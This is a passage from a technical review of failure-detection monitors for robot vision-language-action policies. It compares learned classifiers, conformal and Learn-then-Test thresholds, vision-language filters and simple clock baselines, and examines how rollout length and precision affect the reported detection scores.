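The test is also easier than real use because the classifier had already seen all seven types of alteration, though not the held-out task. In the full system, the predictor runs only if the shift detector flags the scene, so it would have given no risk score to the 45 failures in altered scenes that the detector missed.

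### Classifiers on unfamiliar tasks

A classifier trained on outcomes can also be unreliable on tasks unlike those it was trained on. Podolinsky and colleagues tested this by holding out tasks from both training and calibration. The table uses their early-warning measure, on which random alarms score 20%. LIBERO-10 is a group of long tasks in the LIBERO benchmark, here with part of the camera's view blocked in half the rollouts. LIBERO-X is a larger benchmark with altered scenes. The Mahalanobis score here compares the distance to past successes with the distance to past failures, so it also uses outcomes, but it does not learn which directions in the embedding matter for predicting failure.

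| Held-out tasks | VLA-TuG, familiar tasks | VLA-TuG, held-out tasks | SAFE-LSTM, held-out | SAFE-MLP, held-out | Mahalanobis, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10, π0.5 | 75% | 48% | 35% | 40% | 40% |
| LIBERO-10, GR00T | 71% | 47% | 51% | 39% | 29% |
| LIBERO-X, new tasks | 68% | 40% | 40% | 42% | 31% |
| LIBERO-X, new combinations | 67% | 47% | 41% | 46% | 22% |
| LIBERO-X, new skills | 68% | 39% | 30% | 24% | 16% |
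| Real robot, new task | 48% | 26% | 25% | 20% | 20% |

Every method gives much less early warning on held-out tasks, and on the real robot none is far above chance. VLA-TuG leads in four of the six rows. Podolinsky and colleagues report an advantage of up to 30%, which is the relative improvement on new skills, where VLA-TuG reached 39% and SAFE-LSTM 30%. On new combinations, SAFE-MLP came within a percentage point of VLA-TuG.

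On familiar tasks, the Mahalanobis score slightly beat VLA-TuG in four of the six settings, but on new skills it fell below chance. This fits the explanation of why outcome labels help. Distance from past successes and failures is informative enough when the task is familiar, but when the task is new, everything is far from the reference data, and it matters more to know which differences go with failure.

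*SAFECAST* reports how well SAFE detects failures in altered scenes and with reworded instructions after being trained and calibrated only in familiar conditions. The rollouts added as a remedy contain an irrelevant object or a paraphrased instruction, and the policy may succeed or fail in them. The table gives F1 averaged over many alarm thresholds. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of alarms that are correct and the share of failures detected.

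| Policy | Always raising an alarm | SAFE | Altered rollouts in training only | In calibration only | In both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulation | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| π0, real robot | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| π0-FAST, real robot | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

On the real robot, SAFE had an F1 of 0.41, lower than that of a monitor that always raises an alarm. A constant alarm can get a high F1 when failures are common, because F1 ignores successes that correctly raise no alarm. Still, a score of 0.41 means that SAFE missed many failures or raised many false alarms. Most of the improvement came from adding altered rollouts to the training data. Calibration alone helped less, presumably because a new threshold can't fix a score that ranks rollouts badly. Even with the remedy, the monitor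 for π0 on the real robot scored lower than the constant alarm.

In further simulated tests, pooling many kinds of change, including new lighting and table textures, generally gave worse results than using only extra objects and paraphrases.

All these methods require collecting failures. For π0 on the real robot, *SAFECAST* used 76 rollouts for training and 72 for calibration, and 102 of the 148 were failures. Simulation can reduce the amount of real-robot data needed. A probe trained only in simulation and then calibrated on altered real rollouts had an F1 of 0.52 on the real robot, compared with 0.48 for one trained and calibrated on real rollouts.

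### Limiting missed failures as well as false alarms

Recorded failures also make it possible to guarantee a detection rate, which a conformal threshold fitted to successes cannot do. Podolinsky and colleagues used a procedure called Learn-then-Test to look for a threshold that meets two targets, a maximum false-alarm rate and a minimum rate of early detection. The procedure counts the false alarms and missed failures that each candidate threshold produces on the calibration rollouts. It accepts a threshold only if both counts are so low that they would be very unlikely if the true rates missed the targets. If no threshold passes, it returns none. With at least 90% probability, every accepted threshold meets both targets on new rollouts like those used for calibration.

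They split LIBERO-X into familiar and held-out tasks in 14 ways and applied this procedure and two conformal methods to each split. The table shows how often the targets were met on the held-out tasks, where none of the guarantees formally applies.

| Most false alarms allowed | Least early detection required | Splits with an accepted threshold | False-alarm limit held | Early detection held | Limit held: constant conformal | Limit held: conformal band |
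|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 15% | 7 of 14 | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 2 of 14 | 4 of 14 |
| 20% | 35% | 7 of 14 | 5 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 3 of 14 | 3 of 14 |
| 30% | 45% | 7 of 14 | 6 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 0 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| 50% | 65% | 10 of 14 | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 0 of 14 | 0 of 14 |

Podolinsky and colleagues summarise this by saying that the limits held in up to 86% of runs, compared with at most 21% for the baselines. The 86% covers only the seven splits in which the procedure accepted a threshold, and the limit held in six of them. Counting abstentions as misses would lower the figure to 43% (six of 14). The 21% is the best result in the table for the constant conformal threshold, but the conformal band reached 29% (four of 14) with the 15% limit.

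Much of the advantage probably comes from stricter thresholds. Each calibration set had between 66 and 90 successes. With 78 successes and a limit of 15%, a threshold passes only if at most three successes (3.8%) trigger an alarm. That leaves room for scores to rise on a new task before false alarms exceed 15%. A conformal threshold is set for a false-alarm rate of about 15%, so even a small rise in scores breaks the limit. With the 15% limit, the accepted thresholds flagged 10% of successes on held-out tasks and gave early warning of 27% of failures. The constant conformal threshold flagged 26% of successes and gave early warning of 51% of failures.

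The targets in the first row of the table are also very easy to meet, since an alarm that sounded at random in 15% of rollouts would meet both. In the third row, a more meaningful test, the false-alarm limit again held in six of seven splits, but the required early detection held in only four. Abstention is useful in itself, because engineers learn before deployment that their monitor can't support the targets they want.

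### Monitoring named features

A classifier on thousands of coordinates can raise an alarm without showing what triggered it. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) try to explain such alarms with a sparse autoencoder, a network that approximates each internal vector of a VLA as a sum of a few directions, or features, from a large dictionary. Its loss is the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total activity of the features, so only a few are active at a time. They give a feature a name, such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next", only if that description is true at least 90% of the times the feature is active, including in rollouts not used to choose the name.

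The monitor is a logistic classifier that uses which named features are active, for how long, and how often they switch on and off. Its score is a weighted sum, so it splits exactly into contributions from each named feature. If a robot fails to pick up a bowl, the largest contributions may show that the policy prepared to close the gripper before it detected that the bowl was near.

In simulation with π0.5, this monitor had an AUROC of 0.991, against 0.988 for one that used the full vectors. It caught 99% of failures and flagged 3% of successes, while the full-vector monitor caught 95% and flagged 6%. Its typical alarm came 10 steps after the failure began, compared with 25 for the other monitor, so both mostly recognised failures already under way. On a real robot, its AUROC was 0.70 for a stove task and 0.60 for stacking cups, with confidence intervals that include chance. Ahmed and colleagues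 attribute the weaker real-robot results to operators stopping each failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong, which left few examples to learn from.

The explanations are less reliable than the alarms. A language model turned the concepts into short notes, which gave the correct failure type in only 15 of 48 cases with OpenVLA. For now, the named features are more useful for inspecting an alarm than for better separating harmless novelty from failure.

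### Asking a vision-language model

A vision-language model can assess a scene without recorded failures because it has learned from images and text what usually matters. For example, it can recognize that a person walking past in the background doesn't stop a robot from pouring coffee. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) describes FIDeL, a system that first detects visual anomalies and then uses such a model to check whether they are harmless.

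FIDeL doesn't use the policy's embeddings. A general-purpose image network divides each camera image into patches and turns each patch into a vector. From successful demonstrations, the system stores the mean and standard deviation of every patch vector at every moment of the task. It then matches the patches of a new image to the stored ones at each moment t by finding the cheapest overall assignment, a calculation known as optimal transport:

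W(t) = min Σ γ(p, q) · c(p, q)

Here c(p, q) is the distance between stored patch p and new patch q, scaled by the stored standard deviations, and γ(p, q) is the share of one matched to the other. The novelty score is the lowest W(t) over all moments, so a slow robot doesn't seem unusual merely because it is behind schedule.

Suppose one image has a towel in the left patch and bare table in the right, and a second image has the two swapped. Comparing patches at the same position gives two mismatches. Optimal transport matches towel to towel and table to table, so the distance between the images is zero. This helps when the towel's position doesn't matter, but it can hide an error when the towel belongs on the left.

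FIDeL then uses a conformal threshold for each patch and moment to decide which patches are anomalous. If enough of them are, it calls Qwen 2.5, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters. The model receives a description of the task, the current image, the matching image from a demonstration and a map of the anomalous areas. It must identify the anomaly and classify it as harmless or a failure.

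The system's accompanying dataset, BotFails, covers six domestic and four industrial tasks and includes harmless anomalies as well as failures. In one task, someone walking behind the robot is a harmless anomaly and spilling a cup is a failure. A person controlled the robot throughout, so the dataset tests whether a monitor can interpret observations, but not whether it can predict a learned policy's mistakes. A separate soldering test used rollouts of a learned policy.

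FIDeL's score detected anomalies of any kind with an AUROC of 0.71 on BotFails and 0.87 on soldering, compared with 0.65 and 0.83 for logpZO. The more relevant test counts harmless anomalies as normal. In soldering, this lowered the anomaly detector's TNR by 23 percentage points, because its alarms for harmless anomalies now counted as false. After Qwen filtered the alarms, the TPR was 86% and the TNR 75%, for a balanced accuracy of 0.80. On BotFails, the complete system was 17% more accurate than earlier ones. These figures count individual images, so a TNR of 75% could still mean a false alarm in nearly every successful rollout.

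Like the AND rule in FIPER, the filter can only remove alarms. If the anomaly detector catches 90% of failures and the model confirms 90% of those, the system catches 81%. The soldering results include a few failures that the model wrongly dismissed. Because the model compares single images, it also can't detect when a robot has pressed a row of buttons in the wrong order. Failures in which nothing looks unusual, such as a gripper closing just short of a familiar towel, never reach the model because the anomaly detector doesn't flag them.

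Vision-language models are also slow. Park and colleagues found that Hide-and-Seek was over 2,000 times as fast as a monitor based on such a model, and 13% more accurate. Calling the model only after a fast alarm saves most of that computation, but designers still have to decide what the robot does while it waits. If the model needs two seconds and the robot replans every half second, four planning cycles pass before the result arrives. The robot may complete a mistake if it keeps moving during that time, but stopping would lose two seconds at every false alarm. With an alarm as sensitive as RND in the FIPER tests, more than half of all successful rollouts would include at least one such stop. The FIDeL paper gives no delay for Qwen, but it acknowledges that frequent false alarms would slow the system down.

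Podolinsky and colleagues propose a similar division of labour, with a learned probe in place of the novelty score. VLA-TuG takes about 0.1 milliseconds per planning cycle on a graphics card. When its score crosses the threshold, the robot pauses, and a larger model can choose a correction to suit the predicted type of failure. In one demonstration, the robot was about to miss a mushroom, and a nudge towards it led to a successful grasp. The demonstrated corrections followed simple hand-written rules, and Podolinsky and colleagues did not measure how often these corrections worked.

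## What the reported detection scores show

A monitor can score well without recognising failure, because the length of a rollout often indicates its outcome. In most tests, a rollout ends as soon as the robot succeeds, while a failed one continues until the time limit. An alarm at any point in a failed rollout usually counts as a detection, so a monitor that raises an alarm on every rollout still running after most successes have finished can catch most failures with few false alarms.

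### The best score a clock can get

Suppose an alarm ignores the robot and sounds in every rollout that lasts longer than a time τ. Let S(τ) be the share of successful rollouts that have ended by then, and F(τ) the share of failed ones. The alarm never sounds in a success that has already ended, so its TNR is S(τ). It catches every failure still running, so its TPR is 1 − F(τ). Its balanced accuracy is therefore

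½(TPR + TNR) = ½(1 + S(τ) − F(τ))

The best moment for the alarm is when the gap between S and F is largest. If D is that gap, no clock can have a balanced accuracy above ½(1 + D). *EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) derives this ceiling, which depends only on the lengths and outcomes of the rollouts.

In a hypothetical example, a robot has 30 seconds to fold a towel. Its five successes take 10, 12, 15, 18 and 30 seconds. Three of its four failures last the full 30 seconds, and the other ends after 20 seconds, when the towel falls off the table.

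| Alarm sounds after | Failures flagged | Successes flagged | S − F | Balanced accuracy | TWA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 seconds | 4 of 4 | 3 of 5 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 15 seconds | 4 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| 18 seconds | 4 of 4 | 1 of 5 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 20 seconds | 3 of 4 | 1 of 5 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

Here D is 0.8. An alarm set to go off at 18 seconds, with no camera input, reaches the ceiling of 0.9, but its TWA is only 0.6 because it goes off late.

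Li and colleagues calculated the ceiling for 25 sets of rollouts released with FIPER, STAC and SAFE, and it was at least 0.76 in 21 of them. In the other four, most of the successful rollouts also ran to the time limit. In one of these, all 532 real-robot rollouts lasted 50 steps, so a clock could do no better than chance. Fourteen of the 25 sets are versions of PushT, which limits their variety.

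AUROC can also be high simply because failed rollouts last longer. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, found that the number of planning cycles alone separated failures from successes perfectly in their simulated tests, with an AUROC of 1.000. One of their monitors measures how long the gripper has barely moved. Its AUROC fell from 0.979 to 0.637 when they scored only an early part of each rollout, using the same length for every rollout of a task. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) also reports a perfect AUROC for the number of cycles on LIBERO-Spatial, where successes took a median of 13 cycles and failures 28. When limited to the first five cycles, four detectors had AUROCs between 0.444 and 0.629.

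A detector also has more to recognise when a rollout continues long after the failure. In the simulated tests of Ahmed and colleagues, about 65% of the images from OpenVLA's failed rollouts came after the failure had begun. On their real robot, where an operator stopped each failing attempt, the share was 9% to 14%, and AUROC was much lower. Monitors fitted to equally few simulated rollouts still had a median AUROC of 0.86 or more, so the small number of real attempts does not explain the lower AUROC on the real robot.

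### A clock in FIPER's own pipeline

In November 2026, Li and colleagues compared FIPER with a clock, a detector whose score is the number of planning cycles so far. They ran FIPER's published code on the released rollouts and reproduced its results to within 0.05. They evaluated the clock with the same windows, calibration rollouts, thresholds and choice of settings as the real detectors.

| Task | FIPER: balanced accuracy | Clock: balanced accuracy | Ceiling for any clock | FIPER: TWA | Clock: TWA |
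|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 0.661 | 0.726 | 0.759 | 0.542 | 0.511 |
| Stacking | 0.732 | 0.500 | 0.992 | 0.617 | 0.500 |
| PushT | 0.712 | 0.971 | 0.995 | 0.554 | 0.525 |
| Pretzel | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.900 | 0.676 | 0.498 |
| PushChair | 0.969 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.836 | 0.833 |

The clock matched or beat FIPER's balanced accuracy on four of the five tasks. In stacking, it never raised an alarm because the threshold set from the calibration rollouts was too high. Li and colleagues also give detection rates for a clock that raises an alarm once a rollout has lasted longer than 95% of the successful calibration rollouts. These rates imply a balanced accuracy of 0.98 in stacking and at least equal to FIPER's on all five tasks.

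FIPER's TWA was higher than the clock's on every task, though the difference was clear only in stacking and pretzel folding. A detector can still get a good TWA from timing alone. The best possible clock would have a TWA of 0.646 in stacking and 0.570 in PushT, both above FIPER's, but setting that clock would require knowing the lengths of the test rollouts in advance.

These results don't show that FIPER itself detects failures by elapsed time, as the clock does. In PushT, FIPER and the clock both caught nearly every failure, but FIPER flagged 56% of successes and the clock only 6%, so FIPER's problem there was false alarms rather than waiting. Most of FIPER's correct alarms came before the time by which 95% of the calibration successes had finished. The share that came later was 3% in stacking, about a fifth in sorting and PushT, and a third in pretzel folding.

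PushChair is the exception, as 70% of its correct alarms came that late. This matters because PushChair accounts for most of FIPER's average gain over entropy alone. The released files for this task contain only ten successes and ten failures, although the success rate in the FIPER paper implies about 13 successes.

Elapsed time is legitimate evidence of failure, since an operator should look at a robot that has spent 25 seconds on a 15-second task. But a timer provides that evidence with less computation than a neural network, so a monitor that uses embeddings should have to detect failures better than a timer does.

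### Warnings in the first quarter

A clock used as a detector has no advantage when all detectors are judged at the same moment. Li and colleagues took the rollouts still running at a quarter of the time limit and checked whether each detector had raised an alarm by then. A clock gives the same output for all these rollouts, so it scores 0.5.

| Task | Successes / failures still running | FIPER, whole rollout | FIPER, first quarter | 95% interval |
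|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 255 / 142 | 0.661 | 0.547 | 0.51–0.59 |
| Stacking | 314 / 485 | 0.732 | 0.601 | 0.57–0.63 |
| PushT | 98 / 198 | 0.712 | 0.533 | 0.48–0.59 |
| Pretzel | 10 / 10 | 0.850 | 0.669 | 0.49–0.84 |
| PushChair | 4 / 10 | 0.969 | Too few successes | – |

In the first quarter of rollouts, FIPER was clearly better than chance only in sorting and stacking, where RND alone did at least as well, scoring 0.575 and 0.650. Requiring a second signal therefore brought no benefit this early, although FIPER was more accurate over whole rollouts. RND scored 0.59 and 0.70 over whole rollouts in the original tests, so most of its ability to separate failures from successes was already present in the first quarter.

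A robot that will drop a towel after 20 seconds may look normal after seven, so a low score this early is not always a fault in the detector. In sorting, FIPER's score rose to 0.634 by halfway. In PushT, it was not clearly above chance at a quarter, half or three quarters of the time limit. Its score of 0.712 over whole PushT rollouts is probably due largely to failed rollouts lasting longer, which gives them more time to trigger the alarm.

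The published scores are also flattering because Römer and colleagues chose each method's settings on the test rollouts. When Li and colleagues chose the settings on half of these rollouts and measured performance on the other half, FIPER's TWA fell by 0.040 on average and by 0.153 in pretzel folding, while its balanced accuracy barely changed. FIPER's published TWA was only 0.02 higher than that of entropy alone. Entropy's settings were also chosen on the test rollouts, so this lead may be real, but it is too small to rely on.

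### The same rollouts under two stopping rules

The FIPER comparison uses old rollouts whose lengths and outcomes were already fixed. For a more controlled test, Li and colleagues collected 816 new simulated rollouts with the VLA GR00T, of which 316 succeeded. They let each one run to the time limit and recorded when the robot first succeeded, so they could score the same rollouts both at full length and with the successful ones cut off at success. The clock's balanced accuracy was 0.500 at full length and 0.965 with the cutoff.

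This result follows partly from the experiment's design, since every failure runs to the limit and the clock's threshold comes from the lengths of successes. The experiment also shows that this policy's successes usually end well before the limit.

Li and colleagues also scored each camera image by its distance from images of successful rollouts. Among rollouts still running at a quarter, half and three quarters of the limit, this novelty score had AUROCs of 0.73, 0.76 and 0.68, respectively, so elapsed time did not explain all of the score's performance.

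Much of that information may also be available from the robot's movements. Li and colleagues fixed two classifiers before collecting 1,248 new rollouts of two tasks. One used the task, the elapsed time and the robot's movements and actions, and the other added image novelty. At a quarter of the time limit, novelty raised the average AUROC from 0.772 to 0.775. The gain was statistically detectable but far below the 0.02 they had set in advance as useful. The test does not settle the value of the policy's embeddings, because it measured novelty with a general-purpose image network. The policy also chooses its actions from images, so the first classifier already had some visual information through those actions.

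### How many alarms would be right

TPR and TNR do not tell an operator how likely an alarm is to be right, because that also depends on how often the robot fails. If p is the share of rollouts that fail, the share of alarms that are correct, called precision, is

p · TPR / (p · TPR + (1 − p) · (1 − TNR))

The table applies the average rates of Römer and colleagues to 1,000 rollouts, of which 100 fail.

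| Monitor | Failures flagged | Successes flagged | Alarms that are right | Failures among rollouts without an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIPER (TPR 0.92, TNR 0.65) | 92 of 100 | 315 of 900 | 23% | 8 of 593 (1.3%) |
| RND on embeddings (TPR 0.89, TNR 0.45) | 89 of 100 | 495 of 900 | 15% | 11 of 416 (2.6%) |

If 10% of rollouts failed, more than three quarters of FIPER's alarms would be false. In the released test sets, 55% of rollouts failed, and the same TPR and TNR would make about 76% of alarms correct. For half the alarms to be correct at a 10% failure rate, FIPER's false-alarm rate would have to drop from 35% to about 10%. The false-alarm rate might already be below 35% in ordinary use, with fewer altered scenes.

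Silence is more informative. A rollout without a FIPER alarm has a 1.3% chance of failing, compared with 10% before the monitor is consulted.

### When an interruption is worth its cost

Let G be what an operator gains when an alarm stops a rollout that would have failed, and E the cost of stopping one that would have succeeded. (If a stop costs C and a failure costs H, as in the earlier rule for stopping, G is H − C and E is C.) Acting on alarms is better than ignoring them if

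p · TPR · G > (1 − p) · (1 − TNR) · E

With the numbers in the table, FIPER's alarms are worth acting on if 92 · G exceeds 315 · E, so G must be at least 3.4 times E. For RND, G must be at least 5.6 times E.

There is also an upper limit on G, above which the robot should stop even without an alarm. For FIPER, G must be more than 73 times E for the 8 missed failures to outweigh the 585 successes without an alarm. For RND, the limit is 37 times E. Between the lower and upper limits, the alarm changes what the operator should do.

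Whether FIPER's alarms are worth checking can depend heavily on whether the robot works in a warehouse or an operating theatre. Suppose, for illustration, that checking an alarm in a warehouse takes one minute and correcting a misplaced parcel takes three. Each correct alarm then saves two minutes, and each false one wastes one. Over 1,000 rollouts, FIPER would save 184 minutes and waste 315, so the warehouse should ignore its alarms.

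Suppose that preventing an injury in surgery is worth 50 unnecessary pauses. The correct alarms are then worth 4,600 pauses and the false alarms cause 315, so the surgeon should stop at every alarm. If preventing an injury is worth 1,000 pauses, the surgeon should check every attempt, whether or not an alarm sounds.

These calculations assume that stopping prevents the failure, which is often untrue. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues studied 66 failures of a fine-tuned OpenVLA in altered scenes. They saved the simulator's state at every planning cycle and replayed the rest of the rollout many times from each saved state. Only 14 of the failures had any point from which carrying on would have succeeded at least half the time. Adding the option of a scripted recovery, in which the robot backs away and tries again, raised the number to 34. In the other 32, neither carrying on nor the scripted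 recovery reached that success rate from any point.

They also calculated whether it pays to stop at an alarm, reset the scene and start again. They set the cost of a reset at 1 and the time for a typical success at 0.1. The policy failed in 13.7% of rollouts. The monitor of gripper movement caught 88% of these failures, on average at step 133 of 220. According to their figures, each correct alarm saved about 0.09 resets' worth of time, while each false one cost about 1.24. The highest affordable false-alarm rate is therefore

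(0.137 / 0.863) · 0.88 · (0.09 / 1.24) ≈ 1%

The threshold was meant to give a false-alarm rate of 5%, but the actual rate was 7.25%. Even for a detector that caught every failure at the first step, the highest tolerable rate was only 2.0% to 3.3% of successful runs, depending on the policy and on when the false alarms came.

The tolerable rate is so low because a failure in this model only wastes time, as it might in a warehouse. All the failures were simulated timeouts, with no damage or injury, so the result does not apply to surgery. Monitors can also be worthwhile when failures are more common. With a policy that failed 34% of the time, a classifier modelled on SAFE slightly reduced losses. But good detection scores were a poor predictor of whether intervening reduced losses. Five measures of detection and timing favoured the monitors in 61 of 75 comparisons, but stopping and resetting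 did not clearly reduce losses, compared with never intervening, in any of 15 comparisons.

### What a fair test of benign novelty needs

Testing whether a monitor can recognise benign novelty requires successes and failures from the same task under the same kind of change. Otherwise a monitor can score well by recognising which tasks or changes are hard. In *VLA-Scope*, the type of change alone predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.67. Li and colleagues found that each task's failure rate alone gave an AUROC of 0.84 on the simulated rollouts released with SAFE. The strictest test repeats each altered scene until the robot has both succeeded and failed in it. Both outcomes then start from the same image, so recognising the scene can't raise the monitor's score.

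A score that predicts failure well on familiar images may not do so when the images change. Li and colleagues scored the early images of 20 real PushChair rollouts by their distance from images of successes, and this novelty score predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.94. They then covered a quarter of each test image with a black square, which could not affect the outcomes because the rollouts had already been recorded. The average novelty score rose thirteenfold, but AUROC fell to 0.33. With only 20 rollouts, the exact figures are uncertain, but the score had clearly become more sensitive to the square than to the robot's problems.

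Every rollout also needs the same observation time. Seligmann and colleagues achieved this by letting the robot continue after success, but it may then enter states that no demonstration covers and cause false alarms that would not occur in normal use. Comparing rollouts at a fixed moment avoids this problem but excludes quick successes, which left only four successes in PushChair. To show that a monitor gives early warning, researchers also have to mark when each failure began, because an alarm before the time limit may still come after the towel has dropped.

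Researchers should choose the window, threshold and features on separate rollouts and fix them before collecting the test data. They also need enough successful and failed rollouts. One false alarm in ten successful rollouts gives a true negative rate of 0.9, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.55 to almost 1. With ten false alarms in 100 successful rollouts, the rate is the same but the interval narrows to 0.82 to 0.95.

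Of the tests described so far, *VLA-Scope* comes closest to meeting these conditions. It includes both successes and failures under every type of change, tests on held-out tasks, and computes scores at a fixed moment. Its failure predictor has an AUROC of 0.85, but this figure pools all seven types of change, so it partly reflects how harmful each type is. The predictor is also a classifier trained on failures, and the paper gives no comparable failure-prediction result for a monitor that measures only novelty.
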